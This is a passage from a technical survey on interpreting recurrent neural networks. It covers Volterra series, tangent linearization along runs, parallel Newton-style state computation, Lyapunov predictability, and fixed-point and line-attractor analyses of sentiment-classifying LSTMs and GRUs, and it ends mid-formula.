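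*Functional Expansions* (Dupire and Tissot-Daguette, 2023), a paper on pricing financial contracts that depend on a whole history of prices, derives the series by sampling the input at N moments, so that the output becomes an ordinary function of N numbers. It then takes the Taylor series of that function and lets N grow. The kernels are therefore derivatives of the output with respect to past input values, and one can find k₁(p) by giving the input a small pulse p steps ago and measuring the change in the output. A recurrent network reads a finite number of tokens, so it needs only the ordinary Taylor series.

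Consider a recurrence with one coordinate, hₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), where φ(s) = as + bs² + cs³ + …, and start it at zero. Split the state into parts by order, so that h⁽¹⁾ contains the terms with one input, h⁽²⁾ those with a product of two, and h⁽³⁾ those with a product of three. Let mₜ = xₜ + a xₜ₋₁ + a² xₜ₋₂ + … be the first-order content of the bracket. Collecting terms of the same order gives

h⁽¹⁾ₜ = a mₜ

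h⁽²⁾ₜ = a h⁽²⁾ₜ₋₁ + b mₜ²

h⁽³⁾ₜ = a h⁽³⁾ₜ₋₁ + 2b mₜ h⁽²⁾ₜ₋₁ + c mₜ³.

Each order is a linear recurrence with the same multiplier a, driven by products of the lower orders. If we unroll the second line, the coefficient of the product of two different inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, with i earlier than j, is

2b (aᵖ + aᵖ⁺¹ + … + aᵖ⁺ᵠ), where p = t − i and q = t − j.

This sum has q + 1 terms, one for each step from j to t at which the squared term can multiply the two inputs together. The inputs are carried separately before that step and as one product after it. For inputs at steps 3 and 5 and an output at step 10, there are six such steps. Three inputs can all be multiplied at once, through c, or two can be multiplied first and the third later, through 2b.

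A Volterra series is the closest that a nonlinear recurrence comes to a path expansion. Each term of a path expansion describes one token's route to the output, whereas a term of a Volterra series describes the routes of several tokens to the places where they combine. The series keeps these interactions as separate terms, while a method that scores each token must either divide them among the tokens or drop them.

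For the two-step network, φ is tanh, whose series is s − s³/3 + 2s⁵/15 − …, so a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1/3. There is no second-order part, because tanh(−s) = −tanh(s) rules out even powers. Up to third order,

h₂ ≈ x₁ + x₂ − (2/3)x₁³ − x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² − (1/3)x₂³.

The two mixed terms, −x₁²x₂ and −x₁x₂², make up the interaction. With both inputs at 0.1 they add up to −0.002, the same interaction term found by removing the inputs one at a time. The n-gram expansion is linear in the stored value, so it contains −x₁x₂² but not −x₁²x₂, and it recovers only half of the interaction for inputs of this size.

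Real networks have second-order terms. A gate can produce them by responding to one token and multiplying a signal from another. A bias can also produce them by shifting the resting point of tanh to where its curve is not symmetric.

### The number of coefficients

If a model's output depends on the last L values of a single number, it has L first-order coefficients, L² second-order coefficients and Lᴷ coefficients of order K. Roheda and Krim (2020), in *Conquering the CNN Over-Parameterization Dilemma*, call filters above third order impractical for this reason. Many of these coefficients are duplicates, since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, but *KVNN* (2026) notes that the count stays polynomially large even after removing them.

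Words enter a network as vectors, which increases the number of coefficients further. For a 20-word sentence with 300 numbers per word, one coordinate of the output has 6,000 first-order coefficients, about 18 million distinct second-order ones and about 36 billion distinct third-order ones. The one-layer transformer's tables were also too large to read, but statistics can summarize their structure.

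The recurrence also keeps the series from ending at a fixed order. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) points out that a linear filter followed by a polynomial of degree m has kernels only up to order m. But if the polynomial is inside the recurrence, each step raises the order again. A recurrence that squares its state produces products of up to four inputs after two steps and up to 1,024 after ten.

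Truncation also fails on the tasks that nonlinear recurrence is best at. If the bits of a 20-bit string are written as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, the string's parity is the product of all its bits, x₁x₂ … x₂₀. This is a single Volterra term of order 20. Every lower-order kernel is zero, so a third-order expansion would recover nothing of what the network computes.

### Where the series diverges

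Adding more orders doesn't always help either. The power series of tanh around zero converges only for inputs smaller in size than π/2, about 1.571. In the two-step network with both inputs at 1, the second tanh receives 1.762. The table compares the true output with the series cut off at successive orders:

| Both inputs | Order 1 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 5 | Up to order 7 | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
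| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.804 | 0.716 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 2.000 | −1.000 | 4.733 | −6.540 | 0.943 |

For inputs of 1, each added order makes the approximation worse. The limit for convergence is below π/2 because the series for the first step is nested inside the series for the second. When the two inputs are equal, the combined series converges only if they are below about 0.71. With three equal inputs the limit falls to about 0.42, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the sequence gets longer. This recurrence has a multiplier of 1, so its linear part carries earlier inputs forward without decay. A smaller multiplier would allow larger inputs.

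The power series diverges at 1.762, even though tanh is smooth there, because tanh becomes infinite at the imaginary number iπ/2. A power series cannot converge beyond the distance to the nearest such point. The n-gram expansion avoids this failure by keeping each token's own tanh intact and using only the first-order term in the state, so it gives a finite but inaccurate 1.081.

Some functions cannot be represented by a Taylor or Volterra series. *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* (Boyd and Chua, 1985) gives the example of a saturator, which passes its input through unchanged up to a threshold and then clips it. A Volterra series that is linear for small inputs is linear for all inputs, so no series can reproduce the clipping. A ReLU network has a related problem because the ReLU has a corner at zero and so has no power series there.

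The expansion can also be centred on any input path other than zero, including the actual run, or on a state in which the network has settled.

### Fading memory

A polynomial fitted to tanh over the whole range from −2 to 2 can be as accurate as we like, even where the Taylor series diverges. Its coefficients differ from the Taylor coefficients. Boyd and Chua proved a similar result for systems with memory.

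Their condition, called fading memory, is roughly that two inputs that were close in the recent past must lead to close outputs now, even if they differed a long time ago. More precisely, the present output must depend continuously on the past input, where the distance between two inputs is measured with a weight that decreases to zero going back in time. For any system with fading memory whose behaviour doesn't change over time, and any tolerance, one Volterra series with finitely many terms stays within that tolerance of the system's output at all times, for all inputs whose size and rate of change stay within fixed limits.

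The proof extends the theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. Boyd and Chua also show that a linear recurrence followed by a polynomial readout can produce the approximation, so in principle all the nonlinearity can move out of the recurrence and into the readout. They say it is harder to determine how large the linear recurrence has to be.

Their example of a system without fading memory is a peak detector, whose output is the largest input so far. If the input is a single pulse of height 1, the output is 0 before the pulse and 1 forever after. Boyd, Chua and Desoer (1984) had already proved a steady-state theorem in *Analytical Foundations of Volterra Series*, which implies that the output of a finite Volterra series settles back to its value before the pulse. That value can't be less than one half away from both 0 and 1, so the error is at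 least one half at some time.

A recurrent network can behave the same way. Take hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), starting at zero. If the first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0, the state settles at about 0.96, and if the first input is −1 instead, it settles at about −0.96. The network stores one bit indefinitely, so no finite Volterra series can follow it over arbitrarily long sequences. Parity has the same problem, because changing the first bit changes the answer however long the string is. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, say that the class of circuits with fading memory is very wide but leaves out those with "truly nonlinear behavior".

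An LSTM trained on text may well forget most of its input, and the theorem would then apply. But the theorem guarantees only that some polynomial gives nearly the same outputs. It makes no assumptions about the system's internal structure, so we can't use it to learn what that structure is.

### Kernels from a network's own noise

Lim (2021), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory*, derives kernels that depend explicitly on the network. The method comes from response theory in statistical physics, which uses a system's undisturbed fluctuations to predict how it reacts to a weak push.

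Lim's network runs in continuous time, with random noise constantly disturbing its hidden state and the input added outside the nonlinear function. Because the noise makes the hidden state random, Lim expands the state's probability distribution in powers of the input's strength. The zeroth term describes the network without input. Each later term is computed from the previous one by applying the input at some moment, letting the network evolve without input from then on, and integrating over all such moments. The average output is then a Volterra series whose kernels are correlations between quantities measured in the network without input.

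So in principle, one could estimate the kernels by observing the network run on noise alone. The first-order kernel is the change in the current output caused by a small, brief perturbation at an earlier time. Lim proves that the series converges and is unique. He also rewrites it as a sum of products of two factors, one depending only on the network and the other only on the input, so the series meets the separability requirement. Stacking two such networks gives a series of the same form.

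These results require an input weak enough for the series to converge, nonlinear functions that have power series, and noise that affects every direction of the hidden state. The model also has no gates. Words are hardly weak inputs, since "not" may close an LSTM gate completely. Sampling Lim's equations at regular intervals gives an ordinary tanh network with noise, but the paper is theoretical and reports no kernels from a trained network. Lim also shows that the network is equivalent to a kernel machine, a standard statistical method, but this result applies only when training adjusts just the output layer. Lim describes training all the weights as an open problem.

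### Networks built from Volterra kernels

Recent work with Volterra series mostly builds them into new models instead of extracting them from trained LSTMs or GRUs. Roheda and Krim replaced the usual activation functions of a video classifier with second-order Volterra filters. They stacked the filters, so that two in a row produce fourth-order terms without a table of fourth-order coefficients. On a test with 101 types of human action, and with no training on other data, the model reached 90.3% accuracy with 10.1 million parameters, compared with 88.8% for a standard network of 25 million. The order of every interaction is known by design, but stacking again spreads the coefficient of any particular product over several layers.

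Newer designs save parameters in a way that makes the kernels harder to read. *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks* (2026) represents all interactions of each order with a separate small set of trained polynomial functions and never writes out the coefficients. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) describes VolterraRC, a method that compares two input histories using a single number that covers products of every order and every delay. It computes this number recursively from one step to the next, without listing any of the infinitely many interaction terms.

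*HiPPO Zoo* (2026) uses a linear recurrence to compress the input history into the coefficients of a set of polynomials, then applies explicit first- and second-order kernels to those coefficients. As in Boyd and Chua's theorem, a polynomial readout follows a linear memory. The researchers tested the model on a system from Wray and Green (1994) that has only a second-order kernel. A readout with only first-order kernels failed, while one that included the second order modelled the system accurately. A small MLP in place of the kernels also learned the task, but more slowly, and the kernel could not be read from its weights. The benchmark matches the method exactly because the system's Volterra series stops at second order, whereas the series for a tanh recurrence has no highest order.

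## What does linearizing along a single run show?

An expansion centred on an empty memory becomes inaccurate once the network has stored something. An analyst can instead run the network on a text, record every hidden state, and replace each update by its tangent at the recorded state. Write h*ₜ for the recorded states, and Jₜ for the Jacobian of step t at h*ₜ₋₁. The tangent recurrence is

hₜ = Jₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where bₜ = h*ₜ − Jₜ h*ₜ₋₁.

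The offset bₜ makes the tangent pass through the recorded point, so the recurrence reproduces the run exactly. Unrolled from an empty memory, it gives one term per token:

hₜ = Σᵢ Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ … Jᵢ₊₁ bᵢ.

This has the same form as the n-gram expansion, but each matrix is specific to one run. The word "good" no longer has a single fixed matrix, because its Jacobian depends on the network's state when it reaches the word.

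Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, a paper on training recurrent networks in parallel, give the Jacobian of the GRU. In the notation used here it is

Jₜ = diag(1 − uₜ) + diag((zₜ − hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ′ᵤ) Rᵘ + diag(uₜ ⊙ tanh′) Rᶻ (diag(rₜ) + diag(hₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ′ᵣ) Rʳ),

where σ′ᵤ, σ′ᵣ and tanh′ are the slopes of the two gates and the candidate at that step. Old content can stay in place, change the update gate, enter the candidate, or change the reset gate inside the candidate. Holding the gates fixed removes the two routes through the gates, and the tangent keeps them.

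### What the offset contains

In the two-step network hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with both inputs at 1, the second tanh receives 1.762, where its slope is 0.111. In the linearized step, the stored 0.762 from the first input contributes 0.111 × 0.762 = 0.085, and the second input contributes 0.111. The remaining 0.747, about four fifths of the 0.943 output, is the tangent line's value at zero and belongs to neither input.

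Fixing the ratio of tanh's output to its input left no remainder, and gave the two inputs 0.408 and 0.535. Both descriptions are exact for this run, but they predict different outputs when the second input changes:

| New value of x₂ | True output | Tangent | Fixed ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.889 |
| 0 | 0.642 | 0.831 | 0.408 |
| −1 | −0.234 | 0.720 | −0.128 |

The tangent is much better for the small change but much worse for the largest one, because it uses the shallow slope at 1.762 in a region where tanh is steep.

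Any matrix would reproduce the run if we chose the offset to match. With a matrix of zeros, for example, the offset is the recorded state. So exact reproduction is no evidence that a particular matrix describes how the network works. The Jacobian is special only in giving the right response to very small changes.

The same distinction appears in transformer language models. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) compares two matrices for one input to Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Multiplying the input by a "detached" Jacobian, computed while treating certain intermediate quantities as constants, gives the model's output with a relative error of around one part in a million. The ordinary Jacobian does not give the output. In the two-step network, the ordinary derivatives for the first and second inputs are 0.047 and 0.111, so multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.158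 instead of 0.943. The detached version corresponds to fixing the ratios. An analyst could also build a detached Jacobian for an LSTM, with the same limits as fixed gates and ratios.

The tangent also undervalues gates that are firmly open or shut, because it measures only the effect of small changes, and a small change barely moves such a gate. In the Moneybag example, the sigmoid has the same slope at 4 as at −4, so the tangent gives the Moneybag 0.141, the same as the expansion around an empty memory. If the Moneybag added 12 to the gate's input instead of 8, it would open the gate more firmly but get only 0.004.

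### Computing a run by repeated linearization

Most work on linearizing recurrent networks along a run aims to compute the run faster. A computer normally has to finish each state before starting the next. With Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by following tangents, it can instead guess all the states of a sequence at once. It replaces each update by its tangent at the guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence, and uses the solution as the next guess, repeating until the states stop changing. Because each pass is linear, the computer can combine groups of steps in parallel, which takes about 20 rounds per pass for a million steps if it has enough processors.

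The table shows the method on the toy network, with four inputs of 1 and an initial guess of 0 for every state:

| Pass | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 1.081 | 1.216 | 1.272 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.943 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.943 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| True run | 0.762 | 0.943 | 0.960 | 0.961 |

The first pass is the same as Sun and Lu's expansion around an empty memory, which also gave 1.081 at the second step. Later passes move the centre of the expansion closer to the true states. At the end, the linear recurrence is the tangent recurrence of the actual run, so its Jacobians and offsets are available as a by-product.

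In *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call their version of this method DEER. They show that the Jacobian is the matrix that cancels the first-order error, so near the solution each pass roughly squares the error. In the table, the error at h₄ falls from 0.31 to 0.004 and then to less than a millionth.

The DEER timings used untrained GRUs and always started from zeros. With one hidden unit and a million steps, the ordinary method took 8.7 seconds and DEER took 15 milliseconds, which is more than 500 times faster. The advantage shrinks quickly as the state grows, because combining steps means multiplying Jacobians, and the compute for that rises with the cube of the state's size. For sequences of 10,000 steps, DEER was 114 times faster with one unit, about 9 times with 16, and 1.27 times with 64.

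Lim and colleagues also trained a network with five GRU layers of 24 units to classify worms by their movements, recorded over 17,984 time steps. It trained up to 22 times faster than with the ordinary method and reached similar accuracy. To handle larger states, they split 256 units into 32 independent groups of 8, much as sLSTM divides its state into heads. That network trained about three times faster on images read as sequences.

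The passes can converge quickly even when the network isn't nearly linear, because each one evaluates the real update function at every step and then linearizes again. In the toy example, one linearization around zero is 32% too high at the fourth step, and two more passes remove the error.

### Training can make convergence slow

Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* that Newton's method reaches the true states in at most as many passes as there are steps. The first state depends only on the known starting state, so it is correct after one pass, the second is correct after two, and so on. The proof still holds if arbitrary finite matrices replace the Jacobians, because once a state is correct, the next pass makes the following state correct whatever the matrix.

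This makes it possible to reduce computation with quasi-DEER, which keeps only the diagonal of each Jacobian and so drops the mixing between coordinates. On the worm data, quasi-DEER needed about twice as many passes as DEER, but each training step was 2.5 times faster. It recovers the right states because it keeps evaluating the real function, so its success does not show that the discarded mixing was unimportant.

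The researchers also tested a GRU with three hidden units that generates a noisy sine wave by feeding each output back in as the next input. All the parallel methods converged quickly when the weights were random. After training, DEER and quasi-DEER became numerically unstable, and the researchers had to keep resetting parts of the sequence to zero.

Their remedy, ELK, limits how far the states can move in one pass. It uses a Kalman filter, a method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, and treats the previous guess as the measurement. This shrinks the effect of each Jacobian, so errors no longer grow along the sequence. The table gives their results for the trained GRU on 10,000 steps:

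| Method | Matrix in each pass | Passes | Total time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | Full Jacobian | 4,449 | 1,255 |
| Quasi-DEER | Diagonal only | 7,383 | 642 |
| ELK | Full Jacobian, damped | 172 | 619 |
| Quasi-ELK | Diagonal only, damped | 1,566 | 221 |
| One step at a time | None | None | 96 |

Even the fastest parallel method took more than twice as long as ordinary evaluation. The network has only three hidden units, so its size can't explain the difficulty. The researchers conclude that ordinary evaluation may be faster for chaotic systems, but leave open whether parallel methods can be faster near the edge of stability.

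*Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the Jacobians of DEER and its variants still diverge when these methods generate sequences from systems that are unstable on average. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, still presents damping as the way to stabilize DEER.

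### Large models without mixing

ParaRNN applies Newton's method to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Danieli and colleagues report that it runs up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step implementation, and that three passes were enough in every case they considered. They warn that anyone who designs a new recurrent cell must check again whether three are enough.

To do this, they made the recurrent matrices of their GRU and LSTM diagonal, because storing and multiplying full Jacobians would have taken too much memory and computation. The GRU's Jacobian then becomes diagonal, and the LSTM's reduces to a separate two-by-two block for each coordinate, which links its cell state and hidden state. This removes memory mixing, so a cell with 1,000 coordinates becomes 1,000 independent one-coordinate cells, and only the MLPs between the recurrent layers combine them.

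The LSTM and GRU cells remain nonlinear in their own state, which was enough to solve parity. Single-layer versions of both scored 100%, while a transformer scored 53% and Mamba-2 51%, close to chance. Nonlinearity brought no clear gain in language modelling. At around 7 billion parameters, the LSTM had a perplexity of 9.16 and the GRU 9.19, between the transformer at 9.55 and Mamba-2, which is linear in its state, at 8.62. The stated aim was to show that such networks can be trained at this scale, not to beat other designs.

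Danieli and colleagues make no claims about interpretation, but making the recurrent matrix diagonal removes one obstacle to it. The many routes through that matrix stay separate in an ordinary GRU but merge in the diagonal one. The diagonal GRU's tangent recurrence has one multiplier per coordinate at each step, like a diagonal linear recurrence, so every earlier token has one source weight per coordinate.

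Those weights still fail the separability requirement, because each multiplier depends on the stored value, but that dependence is now simple enough to study directly. A coordinate's new value depends only on its old value and three weighted sums of the current input, one for each gate and one for the candidate. An analyst could plot this function for every coordinate, which is impossible when 256 coordinates control each other's gates. The analyst would then have to look for the interactions between coordinates in the MLPs.

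### Predictability

Why does Newton's method need three passes for one network and thousands for another? Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, trace the difference to how small disturbances grow or shrink as the network runs. They measure this with the largest Lyapunov exponent,

λ = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T J_T₋₁ … J₁‖ as T grows,

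where the vertical bars denote the most that the product of Jacobians can stretch a vector. A small disturbance changes by a factor of about e^λ per step. They call a system predictable if λ is negative, so that disturbances die out, and unpredictable otherwise. The toy network with a constant input of 1 is very predictable. Once it has settled, its slope is 0.076, so λ is about −2.6 and each step shrinks an error about 13-fold.

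Newton's method searches for states that satisfy the update equation at every step. Suppose a candidate sequence has a slightly wrong first state, but every later state follows correctly from the one before. Only the first equation is violated, and only slightly. In an unpredictable system, the final states can still be completely wrong, so the size of the violations gives almost no indication of how far the candidate is from the answer. In a predictable system, small violations imply small errors.

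For an unpredictable system, the constant that measures how well-behaved the search problem is shrinks exponentially with the sequence length T. For a predictable one, a parallel computer can find all the states in time at most proportional to (log T)². Nonlinearity also affects the speed of convergence. A linear recurrence needs only one pass, and a nonlinear one converges faster when its Jacobian changes more slowly with the state.

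### How far a local explanation reaches

These results concern how efficiently states can be computed. But the same products of Jacobians are the source weights in the tangent recurrence, so the exponent also limits what a tangent can explain.

If λ is positive, the tangent is accurate only for a limited number of steps. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues estimate that a forecast with initial error ε stays within an acceptable error Δ for a time of about (1/λ) log(Δ/ε). With λ = 0.1, an initial change of 0.001 grows to 0.1 after about 46 tokens. A change a thousand times smaller extends this only to about 115 tokens. Beyond that point, the changed run no longer passes through the states at which the analyst computed the Jacobians.

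The weights also become hard to interpret. With λ = 0.1, they grow by a factor of around 22,000 over 100 tokens, yet the states of a tanh network or a GRU stay between −1 and 1. The large terms must cancel, so we can learn little about a token's effect from its term alone.

If λ is negative, the tangent stays accurate for small enough changes however long the text is, but only because their effects disappear. With λ = −0.1, a token's weight falls to about 0.00005 after 100 tokens. A network can carry small differences over long distances without either problem only if λ is close to zero. An LSTM can do this by keeping its forget gate near 1.

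A token with a small weight can still affect the state, however. The network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) stores the sign of its first input indefinitely if all later inputs are 0. Near either of the two values where the state can settle, small disturbances shrink about sixfold per step, so the network is predictable. After ten steps, the derivative of the state with respect to the first input is about one ten-millionth. The linearization therefore gives the first input almost no weight, although reversing that input's sign would permanently reverse the sign of the state.

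This case is relevant to text because replacing one word with another usually changes the network's input by a large amount. To find out whether an early "not" still matters, an analyst has to rerun the network without it, or work out which values the network can settle at and which inputs move it between them.

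## Can fixed points and switching linear systems stand in for the network?

A fixed point is a state that the recurrence maps to itself under constant input. With an input of 0, the network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) has three fixed points, at 0.96, −0.96 and 0. At 0.96 and −0.96 the slope of the update is 0.17, so small disturbances fade and the network can settle there. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small disturbance doubles at every step.

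The fixed points also show which inputs change the stored memory, because the unstable fixed point at 0 is the boundary between the two memories. If the state is 0.96, a single input of −1.8 lowers it to 0.11, and it then climbs back to 0.96. An input of −2 lowers it to −0.08, and it then moves to −0.96.

### Searching for slow states

A hidden state with hundreds of coordinates can't be plotted on a line, so Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find its fixed points by numerical search. For a network that moves in steps, they would minimize

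q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²,

which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is 0 only at a fixed point. The search starts from many states that the network visited while doing its task and moves each one in the direction that lowers q. This also finds saddles, which are stable in most directions and unstable in a few. Simply running the network would rarely end at a saddle, because the state escapes along the unstable directions. If q is small but not 0, the search has found a slow point, where the state drifts so little that it barely moves during the task.

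Near a fixed point h* for zero input, the network is approximately linear:

hₜ − h* ≈ J (hₜ₋₁ − h*) + V xₜ.

J is the Jacobian with respect to the state and V the Jacobian with respect to the input. J stretches or shrinks each of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue. Content along an eigenvector fades quickly if the eigenvalue is well below 1 and lasts if it is near 1. Complex eigenvalues produce rotation. In the tangent recurrence of a run, J changes at every step, but here the same J applies as long as the state stays near h*.

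Sussillo and Barak tested the method on small networks with known tasks. One network of 1,000 units had to store three bits, each set by occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on its own input. A search from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and served no obvious purpose. As the researchers increased the size of a pulse that flips one bit, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then switched to the new memory. The saddle has the same role as the fixed point at 0 in the one-coordinate network.

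A network with 200 units generated sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. Its states circled far from any fixed point, but the eigenvalues of the network linearized at the fixed point inside each circle predicted the frequency well.

A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses, so it needed to store two continuous values. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a succession of linear systems, always using the linearization at the nearest of 2,000 slow points. This replacement stored a new pulse accurately (mean squared error 0.0067). When a pulse arrives, the network must also move the previous pulse into the place of the one before it, and the replacement's error on this task was about 11 times larger (0.074).

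### Sentiment as a position on a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler gated network and ungated tanh networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three collections of reviews. In each architecture they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay roughly along a line. Such a line is called a line attractor because, with no input, the state moves quickly to a nearby point on the line and stays there. The position along the line represents how positive or negative the review has been so far. Positive words push the state towards one end, negative words towards the other, and neutral words barely move it.

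If the network starts at a fixed point, unrolling its linearization gives

h_T − h* ≈ Σₜ Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · V xₜ), where k = T − t.

Each term is a route from one word through one eigenvector to the final state. ℓₐ · V xₜ, where ℓₐ is a left eigenvector of J, measures how strongly the word writes into direction a. λₐᵏ is the fraction that survives the k words after it, and the right eigenvector rₐ is the direction in which it appears in the state. This is a full path expansion, because the same eigenvectors and word effects apply to every text that keeps the state near h*, so nothing has to be recorded from a particular run.

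The linear approximation is also simple enough to interpret. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, content decays with a time constant of about 1,000 tokens in the slowest direction and about 100 in the next two. The average review has about 175 words, so by the end the first word keeps about 84% of its effect in the slowest direction and 17% in the next two. To a first approximation, then, the network counts positive and negative words.

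Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the linearization by giving it the true previous state at every step and using the fixed point nearest to that state. Its prediction of the LSTM's next state was off by about 10% of the state vector's length. Sun and Lu's expansion around an empty memory had a 46.6% error for LSTMs, although on different networks and data. The 10% is relative to the whole state, not to the change the new word caused, so the relative error in a single word's effect could be larger.

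The approximation did much worse when it ran on its own predictions. Small errors accumulated until its states diverged from the LSTM's, and it classified much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only around 3% worse than the LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the linearized network failed because its errors built up, not because a linear recurrence can't do the task.

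The line attractor accounts for most of the LSTM's accuracy, but mainly for the part that counting words would also achieve. A classifier that ignores word order scored 93.37% on Yelp, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM. On IMDB film reviews it beat the LSTM, with 88.53% against 86.93%.

### How "not" changes the words after it

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews and found that a GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to nearly that of a word-counting classifier. The GRU was therefore using word order. A sum with one term per word can't represent "not", whose effect depends on the word after it.

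A GRU was trained on an invented language in which one word doubles the sentiment of the next word and another reverses the sentiment of the next four. The trained network had a line attractor, and the two modifier words pushed the state off the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for one step after the doubling word and for four steps after the reversing word. During those steps, the network responded differently to new words, which means that V had changed. Removing the component of the state along one eigenvector destroyed the effect of the doubling word, but destroying the effect of the reversing word required removing the components along a pair of eigenvectors.

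To find which words acted as modifiers in the GRU trained on Yelp, the researchers measured how much V changed when each of the 10,000 most common words moved the state away from the line. Most words changed it very little. Those that changed it a lot included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning", so the measure doesn't match the linguistic category exactly.

After a modifier, the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 tokens. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance among the states that modifiers produced, with words like "not" on one side of the plane and words like "extremely" on the other. Content faded over an average of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. The change in V was simple as well:

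V(h) ≈ V(h*) + Σₚ ((h − h*) · mₚ) Aₚ.

Each mₚ is a direction in the state, and each Aₚ is a fixed matrix. One such term captured 83% of the variation in V across modifier words, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%.

This approximation adds interaction terms to the path expansion. An earlier word moves the state along mₚ, the displacement decays, and what remains multiplies the effect of a later word. Suppose "not" turns an immediately following "good" from +1 into −1, a change of −2. If the displacement decays with a time constant of 4.3 tokens, "good" four tokens later changes by only −0.79, to +0.21. A Volterra series has second-order terms of the same kind, but it needs a separate coefficient for every pair of words at every distance, while this approximation uses three directions and three matrices.

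Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also changed the running network, which gives stronger evidence than the scores from contextual decomposition. When they removed the modifier directions from the state at every step, the GRU stopped handling modifiers but still added up positive and negative words. They also found, unexpectedly, that the network's trained initial state lies off the line and acts like the word "extremely", amplifying the first words of a review. Removing the initial state's modifier component lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane did not lower it.

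As a final check, they built the mechanism into a word-counting classifier by adding 400 modifiers whose effects fade exponentially, along with special weights for the beginning and end of a review:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Word counting with fading modifiers | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp the extended classifier closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU. The researchers trained it from scratch, so this result shows that the mechanism is enough for the task. The evidence that the GRU uses the mechanism comes from the removal experiments. An LSTM gave similar results. The ungated network had no clear modifier directions, and shuffling the words didn't reduce its performance.

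### Switching between linear systems

If one linearization goes wrong when the state moves, an analyst can use several. A switching linear dynamical system has K sets of matrices, called regimes, and a discrete variable zₜ that selects one at each step. Apart from random noise, it computes

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b,

where A, V and b all depend on zₜ. In the recurrent version, the probability of each regime depends on the previous state, which divides the space of states into regions with their own linear rules. Researchers often fit such models to recordings of neurons. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that the abrupt switches often produce unnatural artifacts.

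Once we record the sequence of regimes, we can unroll the system exactly. While the system stays in one regime, the matrix that carries a token's content forward is a power of a single matrix A, and A's eigenvalues summarize it. When the system switches, the product includes different matrices that generally don't commute, so the order of the regimes matters. Eight regimes allow about a billion sequences over ten steps. The sequence also depends on the state, and so on the earlier tokens. Holding it fixed hides the influence those tokens have through it, just as holding gates fixed hides their influence through the gates, although a choice among eight regimes is much easier to study than hundreds of gate values.

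The one-coordinate network shows what this can hide. Near its fixed point at 0.96, its linear rule is

hₜ ≈ 0.17 hₜ₋₁ + 0.08 xₜ + 0.80.

After several steps without input, the token that set the bit has almost no weight, as in the tangent recurrence of a run. Almost all of the 0.96 comes from repeatedly adding the constant 0.80, so the regime the network is in encodes the bit.

A line attractor doesn't have this problem because the eigenvalue λ along the line is close to 1. The constant's contribution in that direction, (1 − λ) times the position of the fixed point, is therefore close to 0, and the stored value remains a sum of contributions from tokens. Linearization around fixed points can therefore attribute a gradual memory such as sentiment to individual tokens, but not a memory that takes one of a few discrete values.

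### Training a network together with its linearization

Choosing the regime for each state is a practical problem too. The numerical search returns a list of fixed points but no rule for which one to use, and the nearest one may be wrong. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, train the rule along with the network. Their model has three parts: a recurrent network F, a linear system with its own state aₜ, and a small MLP, the expansion network E, which proposes the point to linearize around:

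eₜ = E(aₜ₋₁)

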